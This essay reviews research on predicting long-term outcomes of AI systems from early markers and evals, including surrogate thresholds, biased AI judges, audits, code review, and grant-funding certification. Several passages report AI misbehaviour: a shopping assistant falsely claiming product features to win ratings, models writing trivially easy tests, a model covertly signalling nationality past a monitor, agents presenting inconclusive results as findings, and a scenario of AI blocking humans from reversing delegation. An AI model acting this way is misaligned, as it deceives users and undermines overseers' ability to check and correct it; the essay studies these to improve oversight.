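Here 0.05 and 0.5 are the average effects of past changes. Actual effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. An eval gain of 2.94 points predicts a benefit of 0.28 points, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so the chance of no benefit is 10 percent. Schultzberg calls the smallest eval gain that keeps the chance this low a surrogate threshold effect, the term statisticians use for cancer trials. A change with an eval gain of 1 point has about a 33 percent chance of no benefit, so it needs a live test.

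| True R-squared | Eval gain needed to ship (points) | Shipped | Killed | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with an eval whose R-squared was 0.9, more than half the changes would still need live tests, because most product changes have effects close to zero and a small error is enough to get the sign wrong. With an R-squared of 0.6, about 5 percent of the changes that ship would bring no benefit, which is less than the limit suggests, because most score well above the threshold.

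These figures are for a company that knows the true relationship. Schultzberg simulated companies that had to estimate it from past changes, with a limit of 5 percent. With 100 past changes, one in five companies ended up with a rule that broke the limit. With 400, 6 percent did.

Some records are misleading however long they are. If a team scores the same live sessions that it uses to measure the outcome, the scores and outcomes again share errors. In one simulation, the estimated R-squared was 0.98 when the true value was 0.6. A log of only those changes that had already passed an informal check can also produce an estimated R-squared of 1.

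Results also depend on how changes are grouped into decision classes. Schultzberg simulated one class of changes resembling small rewordings, with an R-squared of 0.72, and another resembling a switch to a different AI model, with an R-squared of 0.02. Pooling the two classes gave an R-squared of 0.27. When he applied the pooled rule to the model switches with a limit of 5 percent, 10.6 percent of the changes shipped had no benefit. Under a correct rule for that class, every change would have gone to a live test.

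### Headlines and bank customers

For real data, Schultzberg used 183 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of A/B tests in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The outcome was how often readers clicked, which they do within moments of seeing a headline.

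The R-squared was 0.023 after correction for noise. Imprecise measurement can't explain such a low value, because noise would have reduced the apparent R-squared by only about a third. The fitted rule would have required a clarity gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a headline without a live test, so all 183 changes would have been tested live.

The result is weak evidence against evals in general. Schultzberg used an eval of clarity to predict clicks, but a headline that withholds information can get more clicks because it is unclear. The ratings also came from GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Still, the data show that a precise score can be useless for predicting an outcome it was not built to predict, and that following the rule in that case correctly leads to shipping nothing.

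In a more favourable case, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of an assistant that helps customers of the digital bank Nubank find a missing bank card. It reported how often each version failed the bank's evals and how likely live customers said they were to recommend the service. The two versions with the largest eval improvements cut failures by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the customer score by 37 points. Another version improved very little on the evals, and the customer score hardly changed.

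Gupta and colleagues describe the correlation as strong, and the evals clearly helped them. But there were only ten new versions, many of which built on earlier ones, and the team had used the evals to drop unpromising versions before any customer saw them.

Their other assistants suggest that the relationship between eval failures and customer scores differs from one product to another. For an assistant that helps customers with overdue loans, eval failures fell by only 3.5 points, yet the customer score rose by 40. For an assistant that answers questions about credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, and the score rose by 4.5. Predictions based on the results for missing cards would have been badly wrong for both.

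The delay was also very short because Nubank asked customers for a rating right after the chat. For the loan assistant, a more important outcome is whether customers keep up their repayments, which takes months to learn.

Vendors now sell AI judges that compare two versions of a web page and predict which will win an A/B test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of such tests are mostly wins for the new version, so a judge that always picked the new version would be right about 75 to 85 percent of the time but useless. The paper's own method looked promising at one setting, but a test on fresh data was inconclusive.

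Users can also change their behaviour in response to a new model. A team usually runs its evals on questions that people asked the old model. If people ask a better model harder questions, or phrase their questions differently, its score on the old questions may not predict how well it answers the new ones. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) concludes that a comparison on fixed questions cannot predict the result of a live test without some information about how the questions will change.

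### A judge that is harsher on new answers

Many evals produce too many answers for people to read, so a second AI model, called a judge, grades them. If the judge makes mistakes equally often on the old and new versions' answers, the measured gain shrinks but keeps its sign. Mistakes that are more common on one version's answers are much more harmful.

In Schultzberg's example, a judge passes 90 percent of the old version's good answers and 5 percent of its bad ones. The new version gives good answers 65 percent of the time, up from 63 percent, but it writes in a different style, and the judge passes only 87 percent of its good answers. The table shows the results for 10,000 questions.

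| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Good answers that pass | 5,670 (90%) | 5,655 (87%) |
| Bad answers | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| Bad answers that pass | 185 (5%) | 175 (5%) |
| All answers that pass | 5,855 | 5,830 |

A real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Asking more questions would only make the team more confident in the wrong result. One known reason to expect such differences is that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, so replacing the model behind a product could change how the judge scores its answers.

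The team can fix this by having people mark a sample of answers from both versions to measure how often the judge is wrong about each. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between versions, the measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

### Changes that nobody tests any more

Once a company adopts the rule, it stops collecting live results for changes it ships on the score alone. In the support example, it runs A/B tests only when the eval change is between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. If larger gains stop helping customers, perhaps because the team has learned how to raise the judge's scores, the remaining tests may not show it.

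In Schultzberg's simulation, eval gains above 2 points stopped bringing any extra benefit partway through each run and became slightly harmful. The simulated company kept shipping about 19 of every 150 proposed changes on the score alone, and 31 percent of these had no benefit, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10 percent. A statistical alarm based on the remaining A/B tests went off in only 1.7 percent of runs.

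The alternative is to keep running audits, which are A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the score has already cleared. When the company audited 40 percent of these changes, the same kind of alarm detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically after three or four further rounds of changes. Audits need not delay a launch, because the company can ship a change while withholding it from a comparison group.

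Detecting a break has to lead to a return to live testing. In the simulation, any rule that shipped changes on the score alone would have had an error rate of at least 21 percent after the break, however well the company re-estimated it. There were 59 harmful launches per run with no audits, 31 when the company used the audit results only to update the rule, and 23 when the alarm stopped the rule.

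When an outcome is hard to measure, it helps to choose carefully which cases to audit. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study a decision-maker who sees the marker for every case but can measure the outcome for only some. They select cases based on whether the competing policies would have acted differently, since otherwise the outcome can't help to choose between them, and on how much uncertainty the marker leaves about the outcome. In the simplest version, the chance of measuring the outcome is proportional to the product of the two.

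They prove that seeing the marker first can matter a great deal, even when it does not reveal which action is better. Suppose the choice between two actions affects the outcome only when the marker is 1. A decision-maker who sees the marker can save measurements for those cases, learn the better action from the first measurement, and make no more mistakes. One who must decide whether to measure before seeing the marker wastes some measurements on uninformative cases and, with a small budget, can keep making mistakes for much longer.

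A plain random sample may be safer for catching drift. The targeted method measures least often where the marker has been most reliable, so a new failure there could go unnoticed, although the method keeps at least a small chance of measuring every case that matters to the choice of policy. Lee and Kosorok tested the method on simulated data and on video-viewing records, where outcomes do not take years.

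### Code that passes its tests

AI models now write a good deal of software, and developers usually score the models by running their code through automated tests, which takes minutes. Maintainers of real projects want more than passing tests, because they have to read the code, fit it in with the existing code and maintain it.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pieces of code that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code, and they saw mostly code that had passed the benchmark's tests. Roughly half of the code that passed was not good enough to accept, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were.

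Maintainers' judgments are also inconsistent. They accepted only 68 percent of the human solutions in the sample, although the projects had accepted all of them when they were first submitted. To adjust for this, METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68 percent. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

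The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates matters more for comparing models if it varies from one model to the next. It widened between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Many more of Opus 4's solutions passed the tests, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of them, because the extra ones were badly written. Across all five models, acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. That estimate is shaky, and the difference largely disappears if one counts only models that were the best available when they came out.

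METR (2025) had found a larger gap in a smaller study with harder problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of attempts at 18 tasks from two big projects. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions, 4 of which had passed, and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged. None of the four passing solutions included adequate tests, and most had poor documentation. Fixing these four would have taken an estimated 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people needed to do the tasks from scratch, so the model's work was still useful.

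Neither study let the models respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would. The newest model in either study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and maintainers may judge current models' work much more favorably. Automated tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI notes that some do so because the original programmer wrote them to check for one particular fix. METR looked for this in 27 of its problems and found one case.

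A maintainer usually decides whether to accept code days or weeks after it is written, and that decision is still only an early indicator of how well the code will hold up. In open-source projects, code from AI agents has later been rewritten and deleted more than human code, though this may partly be because people give agents different kinds of work.

### Judging research before anyone does it

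Research managers have to choose between projects long before they know the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can help with this in AI safety. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher strongly preferred one to the other, and a model scores a point by choosing the preferred proposal.

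Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, but only at its highest effort setting; at a low setting it scored 48 percent. The other models were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, even 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the affected pairs rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

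*TASTE* measures agreement with experts' opinions and does not track how any proposal turned out. Before discussion and filtering, the experts agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. A model's score on this benchmark may therefore not reflect how well it picks good projects.

Models did better than in *TASTE* on a test where results came back quickly. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and try again, for at most 120 hours. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so the comparison mainly measured skill at choosing experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks differed from those in *TASTE*, so this does not prove that fast feedback made the difference. The result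 is also little evidence of how well models would choose projects that take years, because these experiments took only hours.

The longest delay in any of these tests is less than a year. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the research literature as of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents often anticipated the broad direction of a field but rarely the specific approach.

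Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a published paper is not necessarily good and that a proposal nobody pursued might have been excellent. So they also asked experts to compare AI proposals and human papers that did not match the later literature, without telling them which was which. The experts thought the AI proposals were less feasible and less likely to succeed. This is some evidence of a real difference in quality, but it is again an early opinion.

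In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, as measured by evaluations. It cautioned that these evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that it had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Simulated results

If a real outcome takes too long, developers can simulate it. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave AI models $500 and a simulated vending machine business to run for many simulated months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished with about $1,570 on average, while a person who tried the same task finished with $844.

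That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs let the same model run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, and staff talked it into giving discounts. The simulated customers had responded to prices according to a formula and never haggled, so the simulation could not have revealed this weakness. The shop did better later in 2025, after Anthropic gave it newer models and better tools.

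A single case, with one model in one shop, shows that a model can make a profit in simulation and lose money in reality. Testing whether models that earn more in the simulation also tend to earn more in real shops would require running several models in both. Even then, a month of trading would be weak evidence of whether a business would survive for years.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used simulation in training instead of testing. Developers commonly train a model by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kinds that get high ratings. But people usually rate an answer before they know whether the advice was good. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely telling a customer that a television has a certain feature, because the customer finds out only after buying it. In their experiments, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied at the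 time but led them to make worse purchases.

An alternative to having raters judge advice immediately is to simulate what happens next and show it to them first. For example, a rater sees that a customer took a television home and found an expected feature missing, and then rates the advice. Models trained this way gave more useful advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The method removes the reward for raising false hopes if the simulation includes the disappointment. Because the experiments used simulated outcomes instead of real ones, they could not reveal consequences that the simulation left out.

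## Certifying long-horizon AI decisions by early markers

Suppose a public research funder is deciding whether to let an AI system choose which projects receive grants. After one year, outside experts rate each project's progress, and the funder counts how often other researchers have cited its first papers. After ten years, a panel assesses what the research led to. The funder wants to know after one year whether it can rely on the AI. The same difficulties arise with any long-horizon decision, meaning one whose final outcome takes years to observe.

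A certificate would be a statement, based only on the one-year marker, that the AI's grants will turn out at least as well as those chosen by the current expert committees.

### What the funder would need to know

The AI has to be compared with the committees because a project can succeed even though the AI passed over a better one. Suppose the funder holds a separate round for each field, splits the proposals randomly between the AI and a committee, and gives both the same budget. Each round, like a single clinical trial, then measures the AI's lead over the committee after one year and after ten. If highly rated projects within a round usually do well later, the ratings are prognostic. But certification requires trial-level surrogacy, which means that the AI's lead at one year predicts its lead at ten across rounds.

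The funder must define the class of decisions in advance, for example as three-year grants in laboratory biology for projects that researchers propose and carry out themselves. If it can settle the definition afterwards, it can dismiss each bad round as a special case, and almost any AI will end up with a clean record. Predicting a new round from old ones also requires all of them to come from the same population of decisions, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in his work on AI products. That assumption could easily fail here. Once applicants use AI to write proposals for another AI to judge, earlier rounds may be a poor guide to later ones.

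The funder also has to follow past rounds to their ten-year results, including those that looked bad after one year. If it cancels every grant with poor early ratings, it will never find out whether slow starters would have done well, so it can't detect that kind of sign reversal. Even after it begins to trust the marker, it will need audit experiments that follow some randomly chosen rounds for the full ten years.

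### How many finished rounds are enough

Suppose 60 rounds have reached their ten-year assessment and none was bad, meaning that the AI's grants never did clearly worse than the committee's. If bad rounds occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in 60 is (1 − p)^60, which is 5 percent when p is 4.9 percent. This record is therefore still compatible with about one bad round in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent at the same confidence level would take 299 rounds without a bad one. A single bad round among the 60 would raise the upper limit on p from 4.9 to 7.7 percent.

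These figures hold only if rounds go wrong independently, which is doubtful when one model decides many of them. A model that overrates fashionable methods will probably do so in every field. If the 60 rounds came in ten yearly batches of six, with a correlation of 0.3 between rounds in the same batch, they would contain about as much information as 24 independent rounds. The upper limit would then be about 12 percent.

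Measuring the link between marker and outcome takes many rounds too. Suppose that across ten finished rounds, the one-year and ten-year leads have a correlation of 0.8. The usual 95 percent interval is

tanh(atanh(0.8) ± 1.96 / √(10 − 3)) = 0.34 to 0.95

If the AI's true leads follow a bell curve centred on zero at both dates, the chance that an AI ahead at one year is behind at ten is arccos(r) / π, where r is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.8, that chance is 20 percent, compared with a 50 percent chance of error for a coin toss, but it could be anywhere from 10 to 39 percent across the interval.

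| Finished rounds | Upper limit on the rate of bad rounds, if none occurred | Interval around a correlation of 0.8 | Chance that a lead at one year is a deficit at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.34 to 0.95 | 10% to 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.69 to 0.88 | 16% to 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.76 to 0.84 | 18% to 23% |

More rounds make the estimate more precise but don't improve the marker, so even with 300, about one early lead in five would be misleading. The funder could reduce the risk by certifying only large leads. If the correlation is 0.8, keeping the chance of a wrong sign below 5 percent would require a one-year lead of at least 1.2 standard deviations, and about one round in nine would qualify. If the correlation is 0.34, the lead would have to be 4.5 standard deviations, which almost never happens. With ten finished rounds, the funder could not tell which of these correlations was the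 right one.

Expert ratings of research are far from exact, though the analysis so far treats them as exact. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

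If the one-year ratings are equally noisy, their correlation with a project's later success can be at most √0.5, or 71 percent, of what perfectly consistent ratings would achieve. A correlation of 0.8 would shrink to 0.57. Averaging over the many projects in a round removes most of the noise from individual reviewers, but not the tastes they share. If experts generally overrate the type of project the AI favours, the ratings will overstate the AI's lead in every round.

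### Choosing with a limited budget

Most funders cannot pay for every promising project, so their marker has to rank projects well. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a decision rule performs when it is learned from a marker instead of the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a version of the surrogate paradox, the marker and the outcome are almost perfectly correlated, but a rule that maximises the marker harms everyone.

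In another example, the marker leads to worse choices than a lottery even though the treatment helps everyone on both measures. To apply this to grants, suppose funding a quick project adds 3 points to the marker and 1 point to the ten-year result, while funding a slow project adds 2 points to each. The funder has 50 proposals of each kind and can afford 50 grants. If it follows the marker, it will fund all the quick projects and gain 50 points on the ten-year result. A lottery would gain 75 on average, and funding all the slow projects would gain 100.

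Xu and colleagues call the difference between the best outcome-based rule and the marker-based rule the surrogate regret, which is 50 points here. They also estimated surrogate regret for online advertising, using records of 25 million users. The outcome was a purchase, the markers were visits to the advertiser's website and exposure to the advert, and the budget covered 5 to 20 percent of users. Marker-based rules beat random choice in every case.

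Their estimates imply that the marker-based rules gave up between about 7 and 32 percent of the available gain, with the largest losses at the tightest budget. They describe the regret as small, but every effect in the data was small in absolute terms because only 0.23 percent of users bought anything. Visiting a shop's website is a natural step towards buying something there. Early citations are less closely tied to what a project achieves in ten years, so a funder who relied on them might lose more.

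### Waiting ten years for a model that lasts months

The funder could collect 60 decisions in its first year by running 60 rounds, but it would still have to wait for the outcomes. If it makes the first grants in January 2027, the ten-year results will start to arrive in 2037.

AI developers replace their models much faster than that. The main experiments in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run used GPT-5.6 Sol. When the study appeared in August 2026, the team was already planning new runs with Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the funder switches to a new model every six months, its first ten-year results will describe a model nineteen or twenty versions behind the one it is using by then.

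It could keep using the original model for the whole decade and forgo any improvement. Or it could upgrade during the trial, but then the results would come from a sequence of models. Online companies have the same problem when they run long experiments on products they keep changing, and *Evaluating for the long term* lists it as unsolved.

The funder might avoid the problem if it could validate the marker instead of the model. Doctors trust blood pressure as a marker for new drugs partly because drugs that lower it in different ways have prevented strokes. Similarly, the funder could test whether one-year leads predict ten-year leads when the choices come from different committees, simple scoring rules and several AI models. If the link held for all of them, the funder would have some reason to expect it to hold for the next model, and much more reason than evidence from a single model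 would give.

A well-tested link between an early marker and the final outcome can still fail with a new model, for instance because the model has learned to pick projects that get high ratings without being any better. Performance can also drop when an unchanged system moves to a new setting. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

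### Using records of human decisions

Funders already have records of grants that committees awarded ten or more years ago. If these records include early ratings, citations and later results, a funder could immediately study how well the early markers predict those results, using thousands of projects instead of a few dozen rounds.

But most of this evidence concerns individual projects. It can show that early ratings predict ten-year results, but not whether a new selection method that raises the ratings would also improve those results. To find that out, the funder needs past comparisons between selection methods, such as rounds in which two committees each allocated part of the money or a lottery decided between borderline proposals.

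The records are also least informative about the decisions the AI would change. Suppose the AI would have funded 80 of the 100 projects that a committee chose in 2016. The results of those 80 are known, but would be the same under either method. The AI would have given the other 20 places to projects the committee rejected, and nobody knows what those would have achieved with the money.

Early ratings and citations, like start-up valuations, can help cause the success they seem to predict. Their link to later success may also be out of date, because researchers now publish and cite differently than they did ten years ago. *Evaluating for the long term* warns that markers learned from older experiments can stop working as the experiments change.

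Another approach is to give the AI the proposals from 2016 and compare its choices with what happened next. A current model has probably read about the results during training, so it could do well from memory. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using research that nobody had published yet, but a ten-year test run today can't do that. Although a model trained only on text from before 2016 would not have seen the results, it would not be the model the funder wants to use.

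Old records are still worth studying. If early citations did not predict ten-year results even among past grants, the funder could rule them out as a marker with little effort. If they did predict those results, that would justify running a trial of the AI but not certifying it.

### What is easy to measure and what is not

The AI researcher Paul Christiano worries that problems like this will become widespread. In *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), he contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping them work out whether they should. Trial and error works well for persuasion, because the result is quick and easy to measure, but it doesn't work for the second task, which requires understanding why an approach would lead to good results.

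Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these kinds of goals, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. People will set AI systems to pursue measurable proxies, such as profits or reported crime, and over time the proxies will stop matching what people wanted. People can improve the proxies for a while, but he thinks this will eventually become too complicated for them. In the grant example, a developer could retrain the AI on one-year ratings ten times before getting the first ten-year result. The AI might therefore improve much faster at choosing projects that look good early than at choosing projects that turn out well after ten years.

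Christiano's *What failure looks like* is a forecast and does not measure how quickly proxies fail. He also did not consider the failure it describes the most likely outcome. In the comments, he wrote that in his median scenario people make AI systems pursue their users' intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

More recent evidence concerns what AI systems can do rather than what people can measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They cite a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as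 if reviewing it for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the inconclusive results as real findings. They also kept going with approaches that were not working and stopped with more than half of the money unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders also had their own preferred answers to the same questions. Newer models may do better. In TasteVal, where results came within hours, the best model already matched the best human expert. Even with better models, a funder would face the difficulty that an AI might become excellent at choosing ten-year projects long before anyone could verify it.

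The study has one encouraging result for early markers. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. They also raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. AI reviewers may therefore help reject clearly weak work, but a funder usually must make the harder choice between good proposals.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

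If results take too long, the funder could have experts assess the AI's reasons for each grant on the day of the decision. This would fit Christiano's point that some tasks require an understanding of why a plan should work.

A training method based on a similar idea comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. In the ordinary version, an action gets credit for what happens later:

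credit = immediate reward + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the future rewards with an overseer's judgement:

credit = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the consequences. An AI trained this way has no incentive to take a step that looks pointless or harmless now but secures a high reward later.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, and its code passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

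In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. The data rewarded discrimination, because nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to reveal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality. But when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval score on the decision that a second, fixed model made from the summary, the first model again hid signals of nationality in its summaries.

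Such a method could protect the funder's early marker. An AI trained on one-year ratings might learn to give grants to people who will later rate its other projects. Under MONA, it would gain nothing from this unless the overseer approved of the choice at the time. MONA does not prevent single-step tricks, so an AI could still win approval with a persuasive argument for a weak project.

The method also does not show that the overseer's judgement predicts ten-year results. Expert approval on the day of the decision is an even earlier marker than the one-year rating, and the experts in TASTE often disagreed at first about which research proposals were better. Farquhar and colleagues found that noisy approval could still produce good behaviour, but their test used a toy world where an agent pushes boxes around a grid.

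Relying on approval can also rule out good decisions that overseers mistake for bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder until they saw how the game turned out. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. Research funders likewise want some projects whose value most experts don't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to catch bad behaviour in other ways.

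Liang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. In their experiments, raters saw a simulated outcome before rating the AI's advice. This approach helps if the main problem is that raters cannot foresee consequences, whereas MONA helps if it is that the AI can influence what raters see later. A grant-giving AI could have both problems, and neither group tested its method on decisions that take years to play out.

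### Better markers and simulated outcomes

AI might also find better markers. It could read every progress report in a funder's archive and test thousands of possible early signs of success, such as how often a team changes its plans.

With few finished rounds, such a search will mostly find coincidences. If 1,000 candidate markers are unrelated to ten-year results, about three of them will show a correlation of 0.8 or more across ten rounds. With 60 rounds, the best of the 1,000 would typically reach only about 0.4, so a truly good marker would stand out. The number of finished rounds therefore limits what even a very capable AI can learn about markers. The AI could partly compensate by using knowledge of how research projects succeed to pick fewer, more plausible candidates to test.

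Simulation could supply outcomes without the wait. Kapoor and colleagues raise this possibility for medicine, where clinical trials would delay new treatments even if AI discovered drugs much faster. They ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs *in silico* (on a computer), but present this as a question to investigate, not a solution.

Simulation is most credible when people can check its parts quickly. Doctors can test a model of how a drug spreads through the body within days by taking blood samples. A simulation of a research field would have to predict discoveries that nobody has made yet, and the only full test would be to wait for them. Farquhar and colleagues see one advantage in imperfect simulators: an AI trained in one cannot learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. But it also cannot learn to avoid problems that occur only in the real world.

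### Authority that expires

If nobody can certify the AI in advance, the funder could give it limited authority that ends on a fixed date unless evidence supports renewal. Accelerated approval of drugs is also provisional, but it lasts until someone withdraws it. With an expiry date, a delay in gathering evidence would end the AI's authority instead of extending it.

Suppose the AI controls 10 percent of the budget for three years. Even if none of its grants achieved anything, the funder would lose the equivalent of 30 percent of one year's budget. Committees would keep allocating the rest, which would provide a comparison and a fallback.

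After three years, though, the ten-year results are still seven years away. The funder would have to base the renewal on early markers, much as the FDA has often confirmed one marker with another. The funder could limit the damage by renewing the AI's authority on good early results but increasing its share of the budget only on final ones. If the share stays at 10 percent, the AI will have allocated one full year's budget by the time the first ten-year results arrive. If good ratings let the share double every two years until it reaches 100 percent, the AI will have allocated five years' budget by then. The funder would also need a rule for new models. Letting each one inherit its predecessor's share would be convenient, but it would assume that evidence about the old model applies to the new one.

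Taking back the AI's authority does not undo what it has already done. A funder can redirect next year's money, but a laboratory that closed for lack of a grant may not reopen, and young researchers who left the field may not return. If the AI takes over all the grants, the committees will disband, and after ten years few people may have recent experience of choosing projects.

Some decisions cannot be reversed. If an AI approves the release of an engineered organism into the wild and the organism spreads, limiting the approval to three years does not help. Each such decision carries its full risk from the start, and 60 earlier cases without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 5 percent.

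Delegation can also become irreversible. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people handing their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said people would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Carl Shulman, commenting on *What failure looks like*, was more hopeful about the period before that point. He argued that people with reasonably well-aligned AI would use it to improve their AI further and would largely reverse the harm from badly chosen proxies. But he agreed that if people had already lost the power to reverse things, they would lose nearly all control over the future.

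Shulman's argument depends on people noticing the harm while they can still act. When outcomes take ten years, they may notice it only after giving the AI more authority for a decade. A funder can still change course in 2037 if it has kept its committees working, but it may have none to return to if it dissolved them in 2030 because the one-year ratings were good.
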